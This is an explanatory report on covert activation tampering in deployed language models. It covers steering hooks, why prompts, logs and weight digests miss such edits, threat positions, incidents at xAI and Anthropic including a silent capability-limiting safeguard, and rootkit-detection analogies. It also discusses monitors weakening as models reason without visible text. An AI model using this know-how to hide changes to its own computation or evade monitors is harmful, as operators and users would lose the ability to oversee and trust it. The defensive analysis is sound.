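# Inference-Time Activation Tampering and the Integrity of Model Runtimes

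## How activations can be edited and why prompts and logs do not show it

A large language model is a program that continues text. A developer trains the model, which produces a file of numbers, often many billions of them, called weights. An operator then runs the model on a prompt, and the weights determine the arithmetic that turns the prompt into a likely continuation. Engineers call this phase inference. During inference the model computes millions of other numbers, called activations, which last for a fraction of a second and which operators seldom keep.

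The software that runs a model can change the model's activations as they arise. The answer may then be different, even though the prompt is still what the user wrote and the weights file is still what the developer shipped. Researchers do this openly and often. Activation tampering is the same operation done without the knowledge of the people who rely on the model. A runtime, meaning the software and hardware that execute the model, has integrity when it computes what its operator declared and nothing else. Anyone who has to establish a runtime's integrity, or judge somebody else's claim of it, will probably start with the existing prompts, answers and logs. These are poor evidence of integrity because of how a model produces a single word.

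### One forward pass

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is". A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each one its number in a fixed vocabulary of perhaps a hundred thousand entries. The model looks up a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, for each token and works only with vectors from then on.

The vectors go through a stack of layers, around thirty in a small model and more in a large one. Each layer does two jobs. An attention step carries information between positions, so that the vector standing at "is" can take something up from "capital" and "France". A feed-forward step then works on each position separately. Neither step replaces the vector it receives; each computes a correction and adds it on. The running total that travels up through the layers is the residual stream. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is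 Your LLM Steerable?*, write the whole climb as one repeated line:

h⁽ⁱ⁾ = Layerᵢ(h⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾)

Here h⁽ⁱ⁾ is the activations after layer i. Layer 13 takes whatever activations arrive from layer 12 as its input. It has no second copy to compare them with, and no step of the ordinary computation checks that layer 12 produced them.

After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

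P(w) = exp(z_w) / Σ exp(z_v)

A sampler then draws one token according to these probabilities, which a "temperature" setting may first sharpen or flatten. The sampled token, here "Paris", goes at the end of the text, and the model runs the whole pass again for the next token. A 500-token answer takes about 500 passes, and whatever interferes with one pass can interfere with all of them.

### Adding a vector on the way

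An activation edit is a change to activations during a run that leaves the prompt and the stored weights alone. The simplest published form is a single addition, which *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) applies at every step of generation:

h′ = h + αv

Steering changes the activation h at some layer to h′ = h + αv. The steering vector v is a direction associated with a concept or behaviour, such as formality or refusal, and α sets the strength of the edit. The remaining layers then process h′ exactly as they would have processed h, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes. According to *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), moving an activation along this direction makes the output more likely to reflect the concept.

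Editing activations can make a concept more likely to appear in a model's answer, but it can't guarantee that. Fan and colleagues steered three small open models towards 150 concepts on 50 prompts, at many different strengths, and collected 1.4 million answers. A judge model classified each answer as missing the concept, coherent and containing the concept, or incoherent. Averaged over all strengths, between 11% and 23% of answers were coherent and contained the concept, depending on the model and on how the researchers had derived the vector. Weak edits had no effect, strong ones made the text incoherent, and the useful range between them varied by concept. The average understates what an edit at a well-chosen strength can do, since it includes settings that were too weak or too strong. Garbled output may therefore reveal a clumsy edit, but it would not reveal a successful one, because the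 experiment counted an edit as successful only if the model still answered the question coherently.

Steering can have the same effect on a layer's output as changing its stored bias. In the simplified notation of *Why Steering Works* (2026), a layer computes Wh + b, where W and b are both stored weights and b, the bias, is the same for every input. Steering changes the output to Wh + b + mv, where v is the steering vector and m is its strength. Because mv is also constant, an unedited layer with a stored bias of b + mv would give the same output, and nobody could tell from that output whether mv came from the weights file or from code running alongside it.

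The other ways of changing a deployed model's behaviour sit elsewhere in the serving stack, which is all the software and hardware between a user's request and the model's answer. Augusto Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, treats the behaviour of a deployed service as the joint product of eight things. Three of them (the original training and two kinds of later tuning) end up in the weights. The system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, and any documents that the service retrieves enter as text before the first layer. Logit processing and the sampler come after the last layer. Activation edits act in the middle, where there is no text at all. Camargo compares what several of these leave behind:

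| Where the change sits | Stored weights change? | Tokens added to the context | Possible trace in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later tuning | Yes | None | None |
| Hidden system prompt | No | As many as the prompt has | Yes, if it leaks or a user extracts it |
| Retrieved documents | No | As many as the documents have | Yes, through their content |
| Activation edit | No | None | None in the prompt |
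| Change to the logits | No | None | None in the prompt |

The last two rows look alike, and changing the logits is already routine. NVIDIA's documentation page *Logits Processing* explains how to plug custom code into the company's Dynamo serving framework to modify the next-token logits at every step, for instance to enforce a constraint on the output. Activation edits have taken longer to reach production software.

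### Open uses, and hooks in serving engines

In the best-known activation edit, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, changed Claude 3 Sonnet and put the result online for 24 hours in 2024. Its researchers had identified a combination of neurons inside the model that became active at any mention or picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, and they turned that combination up. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that the model advised a user who asked how to spend ten dollars to drive across the bridge and pay the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge. Nobody had asked the model to play a part, added a system prompt or fine-tuned it (trained it further on new examples). A transcript would have shown ordinary questions with very strange answers. The researchers made the answers strange deliberately, and an edit towards something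 less conspicuous than a bridge would not stand out in a transcript that way.

Anthropic pointed out that the same technique can vary features connected with dangerous code or deception, so safety evaluators could turn such a feature up or down and observe how the model's behaviour changes. Others want to use edits to fix everyday faults. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested steering on two common faults in models of up to 8 billion parameters: over-refusal, where a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, and a tendency to ignore a supplied document that contradicts what the model learned in training. Steering reduced both. In the over-refusal case, the models kept their general abilities and still refused plainly harmful requests, but they became much more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's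 safeguards. An operator who made such an edit and then ran the usual tests would have approved it. Even an authorised edit therefore needs a record, because its side effects may appear after everyone has forgotten about it.

For years this work took place mostly in research code, where researchers can inspect every intermediate number. Commercial services run on inference engines, which process many users' requests together and gain speed partly by closing off that access. In their presentation *vLLM.hook*, IBM researchers Ko and Chen (2026) surveyed more than 600 papers from six AI conferences. By their count, the existing route to internal states in vLLM, one of the most popular open-source engines, could support about 12% of the methods that need such access.

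*vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM plug-in that adds hooks to vLLM. A hook is code attached to a point in a model's computation that can read or change what passes through it. The plug-in supports passive programming, which copies selected internal states for later analysis without changing the answer, and active programming, which alters the states. The main example of active programming is activation steering. A configuration file holds the settings, but an individual request can override them, so the settings at launch do not show whether a particular answer was altered. The maintainers argue that a provider who discovers a fault needs some way to patch a model in service, because taking it down for retraining would disrupt everyone who depends on it.

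The plug-in also adds little running time. In Ko and Chen's demonstration on a small Microsoft model, generation took about 2.71 seconds with steering and 2.67 seconds without it, a difference of 1.5%. This result covers only one model and one task, but it suggests that an edited model may not be noticeably slower.

A hook is not suspicious in itself. Most of the uses that Ko and colleagues list only read internal states, and several are defensive, such as detecting prompt injection (instructions smuggled into the material a model processes) from the model's attention patterns. They contrast this with the more usual guardrail, a second model that inspects only the first model's inputs and outputs. Finding a hook on a server therefore proves little unless one also knows what code is attached to it and what that code did to a given request.

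### What ordinary logs hold

The usual guardrail is a case of input-output monitoring, oversight that has only prompts, answers and logs of them to go on. Logging practice varies from one operator to the next, but a fairly thorough log of a single request might hold:

- the time, the account, and the name and version of the model;
- the prompt, with the system prompt and any retrieved documents;
- the answer, any written reasoning before it, and any calls to outside tools;
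- the number of tokens, the sampler settings, the response time and any errors;
- sometimes the probabilities of the tokens that the model chose.

Suppose someone edited the model's activations during a logged run. The log still contains the prompt the user sent, and the model's name is unchanged because it is a label from a configuration file. If the operator also keeps a digest of the weights (a short code computed from the file, which changes if the file does), the digest still matches because nobody has changed the file. The token count is the same because the edit added no tokens to the context. The token probabilities are the ones the model computed, but it computed them several layers after the edit, so they include its effect.

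Every log entry is true, so the usual remedies for forged logs do not help. An investigator could prove that nobody had altered the log and still learn nothing about the activations.

The log does not include the activations, the list of hooks attached at the time, or the logits before any processing. The main reason is size. For a model with 32 layers whose activations are vectors of 4,096 numbers, at two bytes per number, storing one vector per layer takes about 262 kilobytes per token. A 1,000-token answer would therefore need 262 megabytes, while its text fits in roughly 4 kilobytes. Engines can save some of this data on request. vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* documents a feature that stores activations from intermediate layers for purposes such as training smaller models or offline analysis. An operator has to configure it, and has no reason to do so just to record who asked what.

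A model's written reasoning may not reliably fill this gap. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, describe it as common practice to have one language model monitor another by reviewing its actions, its written chain of thought, or both. But the UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that this oversight is weakening as models solve harder problems without visible reasoning. According to the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, with no written working, while earlier models had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes.

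### Camargo's attribution problem

Camargo's paper contains a short proof that collecting more answers does not help an auditor determine which part of the system is responsible for what the answers show. This holds even if the auditor puts the same question to the service ten thousand times.

Camargo worries most about a commercial case, in which a general-purpose assistant recommends one brand somewhat more often than its rivals and nothing marks the recommendation as an advertisement. The preference might come from the training data, a hidden instruction, or something that acts on the model as it runs. Camargo calls the difficulty of telling these causes apart the Inference Attribution Problem.

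The proposition concerns the next word in one fixed context. Let P be the probabilities that the unmodified model gives to each possible word, and let Q be any other set of probabilities that gives no chance to a word P rules out. Then some adjustment to the logits will make the model's output follow Q exactly. The condition on Q is mild, because softmax never gives a word a probability of exactly zero.

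The adjustment used in the proof adds the logarithm of Q/P to each word's logit. Softmax raises e to the power of each logit, so this addition multiplies the word's probability, P, by Q/P, which gives Q. The results already sum to one, so the final division changes nothing. A second system could have different weights that produce Q directly and a runtime that adjusts nothing. Both systems would give every word the same probability, so they would be equally likely to produce any given set of answers.

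An edited model and an unedited one can give the same answers with the same probabilities, so sampling their answers cannot show which was edited. Suppose an assistant sorts applications and its next word must be "approve", "refer" or "reject", with logits of 2, 1 and 0. Raising e to those powers gives 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the runtime changes the logits to 1, 2 and 0, the probabilities become 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090, and most applications are now referred. The adjustments to the logits are −1, +1 and 0, and each equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old. Now suppose another developer trains a model whose own logits for this prompt are 1, 2 and 0, and runs it unedited. An auditor who asks either service ten thousand times should expect about 2,447 approvals, 6,652 referrals and 900 rejections.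 Another ten thousand answers would give more precise estimates of the three proportions but would not help the auditor tell whether the runtime had edited the logits.

This result is about logits. Camargo says that it extends "conceptually" to activation edits but does not prove this. An activation edit has less freedom than a change to the logits, because a vector of a few thousand numbers cannot set a hundred thousand probabilities independently, so such an edit cannot reach every target Q. But the attribution problem requires only that some unedited model give the same probabilities as the edited one, and the observation about the bias in *Why Steering Works* supplies such a model for the simplest kind of edit. If the edit adds the same vector at every position, adding that vector to the stored bias and removing the hook produces a model with the same probabilities for every prompt, apart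 from rounding. In the three-word case, if the final activation is just three numbers that serve directly as the logits, adding the vector (−1, 1, 0) to the activation (2, 1, 0) gives (1, 2, 0). An edit that switches on only for certain requests has no equally simple unedited equivalent, though nothing rules out a model whose training happened to make it behave the same way.

### How far the result reaches

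The proposition is about inferring the cause of a behaviour from outputs alone. It does not mean that activation edits are undetectable, since noticing that the behaviour has changed is a different and often much easier task.

An edit is easier to detect with a trusted reference, which is a copy of the model or a machine that the auditor has good reason to believe is correct. Suppose the sorting assistant's auditor knows from such a reference that the probability of "approve" should be 0.665. Fifty answers from the live service should then include about 33 approvals. The edited service would give about 12, and chance alone will practically never produce a gap that large. Real services are harder to test because many return only text, and a free-form answer does not fit neatly into one of three categories. For these, Camargo suggests comparing the meaning of repeated answers, which is a cruder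 measure but can still detect a consistent bias.

But a confirmed difference does not rule out most of the possible causes. The operator may have moved to a newer version of the model, rewritten the system prompt, changed the document store or altered a sampler setting, and any of these could shift the proportions without an edit to the activations. As Camargo notes, the same named model can also behave differently on two dates because the software around it has changed, so a reference from March is weak evidence about a service in June unless somebody recorded the whole configuration both times.

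The result also no longer holds once the auditor has more than outputs. Camargo lists several things that could resolve the ambiguity, including extra assumptions about the system, privileged access, instruments inside the runtime, a run on a reference machine, and signed statements from the hardware about what it is executing. The experiment by Fan and colleagues illustrates how useful such access can be. To study what steering does inside a model, they passed the same tokens through it twice, once with the steering vector and once without. Since the text was identical, any difference between the two sets of activations had to come from the edit. An auditor outside the service cannot make this comparison because they have neither set of activations.

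The paper is conceptual. Camargo ran no tests on commercial services and says the work does not establish that any major provider secretly steers its model's answers. The paper's scenarios describe what existing engineering would make possible.

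## Who could tamper with a running model, and what has happened in public

Camargo's argument leaves open who would change a service from inside its runtime. To edit activations, someone has to add code to the serving stack or change the settings of code already running there. That person could be an insider with permission to deploy software, or an intruder. It could also be an outsider who puts the change in a model file or a dependency (another developer's software that the operator's software relies on), which the operator then installs without knowing what it contains.

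### Three positions and their traces

| Position | Access | Evidence it would leave | How the evidence could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider with deployment rights | Can change the code, settings or prompts that the operator runs | Change history, review records, account activity, settings at launch | The insider may skip the review or alter the records |
| Intruder in the serving stack | Can reach the machines or software that handle requests, without permission | Unfamiliar logins or processes; running software that differs from the approved version | An intruder with enough control can falsify what a machine reports about itself |
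| Change hidden in a model file or dependency | Has no access to the running service; the operator installs the change | The altered file, whose digest differs from that of a clean copy | There is no clean copy if the publisher's own version contains the change |

An insider's change should be the easiest to trace, because deployment systems usually log who changed what. But only the operator has those logs. A bank that rents a model over the internet cannot read them, so it could not tell a change that all the provider's managers had approved from one that a single engineer had made secretly.

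When a change arrives in a model file, the operator's own staff install it through the approved process, so the change history and access logs are both in order. Besides the weights, some file formats include the computation graph, which is the list of operations the software performs with the weights. Security researchers have shown that altering the graph can change a model's behaviour without changing any weights. A digest of the weights alone would miss this, as would a signed manifest (a list of what the operator means to run) that omitted the graph.

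Benchmark scores are not a reliable way to detect tampering from any of these positions. Published experiments show that edits inside the forward pass can change a model's behaviour without reducing its general ability, as when Goyal and Daumé steered models away from over-refusal. Researchers have also demonstrated weaknesses outside the model, in serving caches, where an engine keeps earlier results for reuse, and in gateway callbacks, which are code that runs as requests pass between users and models.

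### The Grok prompt changes

The clearest public examples of the insider route come from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and its chatbot Grok. In February 2025, users found that Grok's system prompt had a new instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who thought the change would help and pushed it without asking anyone to confirm it. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) dates Babuschkin's confirmation to February 23. xAI reverted the change after users pointed it out. Users could find the instruction because xAI let them see its system prompts, and Babuschkin took the episode as a sign that this openness worked.

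At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, somebody changed the prompt again, this time for the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. The bot began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when answering questions about unrelated topics, such as business software. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said that the change was unauthorised and had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made the change had bypassed the company's existing code review process for prompts. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI reversed the change after an investigation.

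xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and to have a team watching Grok's answers around the clock. Its statement named nobody and gave no technical detail. Grok itself blamed a "rogue employee" in a reply to a user, but a chatbot has no way of knowing who edits its prompt. The better reasons for thinking that this was an insider are the circumvented review and the company's own choice of remedy.

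Both incidents were prompt edits, and neither is evidence that anyone has tampered with activations. They show that one person can change what a widely used assistant tells the public, and that a review process can fail to prevent it. People discovered the February edit by reading the instruction, and the May edit because the answers were so strange. If an activation edit had caused the same bias, the prompt on GitHub would have looked normal. The new checks on employees would help against such an edit only if they covered serving code and its settings as well as prompts. A monitoring team would notice a bot that answers a software question with South African politics, but it would probably not notice one that had become slightly more favorable to a particular politician.

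### Three serving bugs at Anthropic

Accidental faults give some evidence of how long a less noticeable change would last. In August and early September 2025, three separate faults in Anthropic's serving systems lowered the quality of Claude's answers. The fullest figures are in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unofficial condensed copy of the account Sam McAllister wrote for the company.

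| Fault | Began | Effect | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | August 5 | Some Claude Sonnet 4 requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | September 4, with the rollout continuing into mid-September |
| Misconfigured servers using Google's TPU chips | August 25 | Very unlikely tokens sometimes received a high probability, so that Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers | September 2 |
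| Compiler bug in choosing the next token | August 25–26 | The most probable token sometimes dropped out of consideration | September 4 for Claude Haiku 3.5, September 12 for Claude Opus 3 |

The routing error at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic between servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) also gives the 16% figure. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The routing was also "sticky", so a user whose request had gone to the wrong server once would probably be sent there again, while a colleague with the same subscription might notice no problem.

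The compiler bug is the closest of the three to tampering, since it changed the model's choice of words after the weights had been applied. Claude computed its token probabilities in a 16-bit number format, while the TPU's processors work natively in 32 bits. The compiler, which translates the engineers' code into instructions for the chip, converted only some operations to the larger format, so different steps could produce different answers for which token was most probable. Engineers had added a workaround for a related symptom in December 2024. They removed it in late August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause, which exposed a deeper fault: a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens returned completely wrong results for some batch sizes.

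For example, the sorting assistant from the previous section gave probabilities of 0.665 to "approve", 0.245 to "refer" and 0.090 to "reject". If "approve" is removed, the other two words share the whole probability, so "refer" rises to 0.731 and "reject" to 0.269. The weights and the prompt are unchanged, but the assistant can no longer approve an application that it would most likely have approved.

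The routing error ran for thirty days before Anthropic corrected it. According to the company's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), engineers had found two bugs by September 9 and announced on September 12 that they had identified the root causes. They had the weights, the source code, the servers and a stream of complaints to work from.

Anthropic's evaluations had missed the problem. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's explanation that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, so a test that scores only the final result may not register them. Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading many of the conversations that had gone wrong. The symptoms differed between models and chips, and when complaints jumped on August 29, nobody at first connected them with that day's traffic change. The compiler bug was even harder to pin down. According to *A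 Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, and the fault came and went depending on which operations ran around it and whether debugging tools were switched on. Attaching instruments to a runtime may therefore change the behavior they are meant to detect.

Afterwards Anthropic built more sensitive evaluations and began running them continuously on its production systems, where a routing fault can show up.

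### The Claude Code complaints of 2026

Anthropic had a similar problem the following spring. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes users reporting very different symptoms depending on when they used the tool and which features they relied on. In April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the model.

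On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because long pauses were making the program look frozen. It told users about the change and reversed it on April 7 after they objected. On March 26, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning again on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had acted as it did. On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the length of Claude's messages. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from it. Engineers later removed the prompt's lines one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

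The idle-session bug is the most instructive of these for a defender. It got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and Anthropic's own staff using the product. Two unrelated experiments hid it from anyone trying to reproduce it, one of them by suppressing it in most command-line sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took over a week. When Anthropic later had its models review the faulty code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and the older Opus 4.6 did not.

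Users complained about the changed behaviour early in both years, but finding the cause took longer. In 2026, Anthropic began investigating in early March but could not at first distinguish these complaints from the ones any product attracts. A deliberate edit could take even longer to explain, because whoever made it would try to avoid symptoms that users complain about. However, these faults were intermittent and nobody had been looking for them. A team that compared its live servers with a trusted reference every day might have caught some of them much sooner.

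Anthropic also wrote that it could immediately confirm that the API (the interface through which other companies' software uses Claude) and the inference layer were unaffected. The claim may well be right, but Anthropic did not explain how it could confirm this, and customers could not check it themselves.

### A hidden change that the provider approved

Among these cases, a safeguard came closest to an activation edit in production. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, alongside Claude Mythos 5, a version for a small number of trusted partners. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for both, the two models have the same weights but different safeguards. A customer therefore could not use a digest of the weights to determine which model was answering.

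Most of Fable 5's safeguards were visible. If a classifier (a program that sorts requests by type) detected a cybersecurity or biology request, a weaker model took over and the user saw a notice. According to the original text of the card, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), the safeguard for requests about building frontier language models would instead limit the model's effectiveness without telling the user. It would do this "through methods such as" changes to the prompt, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which usually trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the main ones unchanged. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

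That wording does not establish which method Anthropic used. The revised card adds only that the first version "involved runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". Anthropic may have used steering vectors or may only have listed them as an option. Either way, this was not tampering, because Anthropic had authorised the change and published the policy, but a user could not tell which answers the change had weakened.

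The policy lasted about a day. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers and developers objected within hours of the release, and that Anthropic apologised and agreed to make the safeguard visible. Such requests now go to a Claude Opus model instead.

People learned of the safeguard from a paragraph in a 319-page document. Nobody had caught it by testing the service, and random testing would have been a poor way to find it. If the affected requests had been spread evenly through the traffic, an auditor sending a thousand ordinary requests would have had about a 26% chance of hitting at least one. They were concentrated on a few specialised subjects, so the real chance was probably lower, and a hit would have looked like a mediocre answer. According to the revised card, early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, which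 Anthropic interpreted as apparent distress in the model, but the version it launched did not increase such distress. A clumsy runtime change can cause visible symptoms, but its developers may remove them before anyone outside sees them.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out another drawback of hiding a safeguard. Users cannot complain about a harmless request being blocked if they never see the block, so the provider loses the feedback it would normally use to make the safeguard more accurate. The post also gives a legitimate reason for hiding it, since attackers using automated methods to get past a classifier can learn from each visible refusal. In the comments, one reader thought that a state-backed team would learn to recognise the weakened answers within hours. Another doubted it, because a team that had never seen the model at full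 strength would have nothing to compare them with. The second reader seems to be right, at least for anyone without a trusted reference. A third reported that the new, visible safeguard had moved them to the weaker model while they were checking the mathematics in a research paper, and that its work was good enough that they would not have known without the notice.

### Is anyone likely to do this?

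None of these cases is a confirmed malicious activation edit in a production service. The xAI cases were prompt edits, Anthropic's faults were accidents or ordinary product decisions, and the company had approved the Fable 5 safeguard. These cases don't show how common malicious activation edits are, because one could not be confirmed from ordinary logs.

Activation edits may well stay rare. The February change to Grok took one line of plain English, while steering requires access to layers that commercial engines mostly close off. Fan and colleagues found that steering often fails even with that access. Someone with enough control to install a hook could generally get a more reliable result with less work by rewriting the prompt or loading different weights.

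In *Notes on Inference Integrity*, the research organisation Forethought argues that the Fable 5 episode proved that hidden changes at inference time are entirely feasible. It says a company could apply them to one political party, one demographic group or one person, and withdraw them quickly. A government might pressure a company that had built such a system to use it for other ends, as governments have pressured social media companies over what people may post. Forethought wants companies to pledge not to use undisclosed interventions like these, and to hold the whole deployed system to the standards they publish for the model. It concedes that pledges are weak protection until third parties can verify them.

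Most of this applies equally to a hidden prompt that switches on for certain users, so it does not show that anyone would choose to edit activations in particular. The reason to edit activations is that easier methods leave more evidence. Users could read Grok's instruction because it was text, and changed weights produce a different digest. When an operator publishes its prompts or starts checking its weights, tampering with those becomes riskier, but editing activations does not. An insider at a provider that already runs classifiers and steering for legitimate purposes would also avoid much of the technical difficulty, and might need only to change a setting.

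The likelihood of activation tampering depends a good deal on what an operator has already secured. Where any engineer can rewrite the system prompt without review, activation edits are a remote worry and securing the prompt matters more. Tampering is a more serious possibility at a company that reviews every prompt change, verifies its weights at launch and keeps hooks in its serving engine, because the activations may be the only part of the system that nobody checks.

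## What rootkit and hardware trojan detection teach

Security researchers have spent decades looking for changes to systems that seem to work normally. Rootkits and hardware trojans are similar enough to activation tampering to be worth studying. A rootkit is software that makes a compromised computer give false information about its own state, usually to hide an intruder's files and programs from the owner. A hardware trojan is a hidden change to a chip that someone at the factory could make without the designer's knowledge. Researchers have tested detection methods for both on known examples and counted the misses and false alarms.

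A rootkit defeats ordinary tests because their results pass through it. When an administrator asks the operating system for a list of running programs, the rootkit can remove an intruder's entries before the list reaches the screen. The rest of the list is correct, the computer still does its job, and asking again gives the same incomplete list. A hardware trojan is usually inactive during tests, so the chip gives the right answers. An edited model can present both difficulties because its logs leave out the activations and the edit may affect only a few requests.

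### Two views of one computer

One way to find a rootkit is to search for its mechanism, such as a hook, which is code that intercepts requests to the operating system. *Detecting Stealth Software with Strider GhostBuster* (Wang, Beck and colleagues, 2005) objects that this search misses any rootkit that works differently and flags legitimate software that intercepts the same requests, for instance to patch a fault in memory. Searching a model server for hooks would have the same weaknesses.

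The Microsoft researchers instead looked for the effect of hiding. Their tool, GhostBuster, lists a computer's files twice. A high-level scan queries the operating system in the usual way, and a low-level scan reads the disk's master index directly. Any file that appears only in the low-level scan is hidden. Wang and colleagues call this a cross-view comparison, since it compares two views of the same state at the same moment. The more common cross-time comparison compares the current state with an earlier snapshot. It can detect malware that hides nothing, but it also picks up every legitimate change since the snapshot. A cross-view comparison gives few false alarms because legitimate programs rarely hide.

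GhostBuster detected all 12 hiding programs in the experiments, which included rootkits, keystroke loggers and commercial file hiders. On seven of the eight test machines, the file scan took 30 seconds to 7 minutes, and it produced no false alarms on any of them. The scan for hidden programs and modules took at most 5 seconds.

A rootkit called FU hid a program by removing it from the list inside the operating system that the low-level scan treated as the truth. The program kept running because the system does not use that list to decide what runs. The researchers found it only after they switched to a different internal record. They call such records a "truth approximation", a useful phrase for anything a checker reads from inside the system it is checking.

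A safer version restarts the computer from a clean CD, so that the rootkit is not running, and compares the disk with the earlier high-level scan. This is less convenient, and some ordinary files change in the minutes between the scans, which causes false alarms. All but one machine gave two or fewer. The exception gave seven, and turning off a management service reduced that to two. The researchers also tried the method on an infected virtual machine, switching it off and scanning its disk from the host. Both scans then covered the same data, and there were no false alarms.

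Cross-view comparison finds only what somebody has hidden from one of the views. Most Windows rootkits of the time left the operating system's own files unchanged and registered themselves as extensions, as legitimate software does. Wang and colleagues point out that a digest of the operating system would therefore have been hard to use against them. Similarly, if a serving engine accepts plug-ins, its own files may all match their digests while an unapproved plug-in runs beside them. To check the list of plug-ins, the operator must already have recorded which ones belong there.

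### An observer on a separate card

A checker that runs on a compromised computer depends on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory and every other program. *Copilot* (Petroni, Fraser and colleagues, 2004) moved the checker onto a separate card with its own processor. The card plugs into the computer and reads its memory directly, without using or notifying the kernel. It reports to an administrator's laptop over its own cable, so an intruder who controls the computer can't suppress the report. The laptop also polls the card regularly, so a missing reply counts as a warning.

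Copilot computes digests of the code of the kernel and any loaded modules, and of the table the kernel uses to look up which function handles each kind of request. It recomputes them every 30 seconds and reports any difference. Petroni and colleagues installed 12 Linux rootkits, and Copilot detected each one within 30 seconds. Checking at that interval reduced a busy web server's throughput by 0.84%. Checking every 5 seconds reduced it by 3.8%, and checking continuously reduced it by 13.5%.

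The Copilot card can read main memory but cannot pause the processor or inspect its registers, so it can never guarantee that no bad code has run. It also has trouble with data that change quickly, such as the list of running programs, because it may read them halfway through an update. Activations change far faster, so a card like Copilot would be a poor way to watch them. It would be better suited to the parts of a model server that ought to stay the same, such as its code and its table of attached hooks. It would also need access to the memory of the AI chips, which do most of the computation.

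Later designs kept the separate observer but changed the hardware. *A Coprocessor-Based Introspection Framework Via Intel Management Engine* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues) uses a small processor that Intel already builds into its machines, so it needs no extra card.

### Checking where the kernel can go next

Copilot's prototype monitored only one of the Linux kernel's many tables of functions. Two years later, Petroni, Fraser and colleagues wrote that rootkits had already moved beyond the tampering that such monitors detect. Each new check covered only one known target, so intruders switched to others.

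Petroni and Hicks (2007), in *Automated Detection of Persistent Kernel Control-Flow Attacks*, looked for rootkits by checking whether the kernel had been redirected from an approved function to an unapproved one. Nearly every rootkit has to do this, because an intruder who wants the kernel to do something new must get it to run new code, and that usually requires redirection. The permitted routes between functions form the control-flow graph, and a program has control-flow integrity if it follows only those routes. Of the 25 Linux rootkits they analysed, 24 violated control-flow integrity, all through changes that stayed in place.

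Their monitor runs in a software layer beneath the operating system. On each pass, it first compares the kernel's code with trusted copies. It then follows every chain of references from the kernel's global variables to find the stored addresses of functions that the kernel might call later, and checks that each address leads to approved code. An average pass visited 82,097 objects, checked 39,278 addresses and took 0.6 seconds on a two-processor setup. Because the kernel keeps running during the pass, the monitor sometimes reads half-updated data, so it raises an alarm only if it finds the same violation twice in a row.

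Petroni and Hicks could install 18 of the rootkits on their test system. The monitor detected 17 and gave no false alarms. The one it missed, called hp, removes a program from a list without redirecting any code. The result is strong, but none of these rootkits was written to evade this monitor. Petroni and Hicks acknowledge that an intruder could evade it by repeatedly making changes that each last less than the time between its checks.

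A similar monitor for a model server would check which functions can run at each layer. It would find an unapproved hook even while the hook was idle. But it would miss a change to an approved hook's settings, because the code would follow the same path and only the data would differ, which is also why the original monitor missed hp. A server that uses steering legitimately therefore needs a separate check on the settings.

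### Why chip tests miss a trojan

Many companies design chips and pay outside factories to make them. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint* (Jin and Makris) explains that a trojan added at the factory typically has a trigger, which activates under a rare condition, and a payload, which then does the damage, such as corrupting a result or leaking a secret key.

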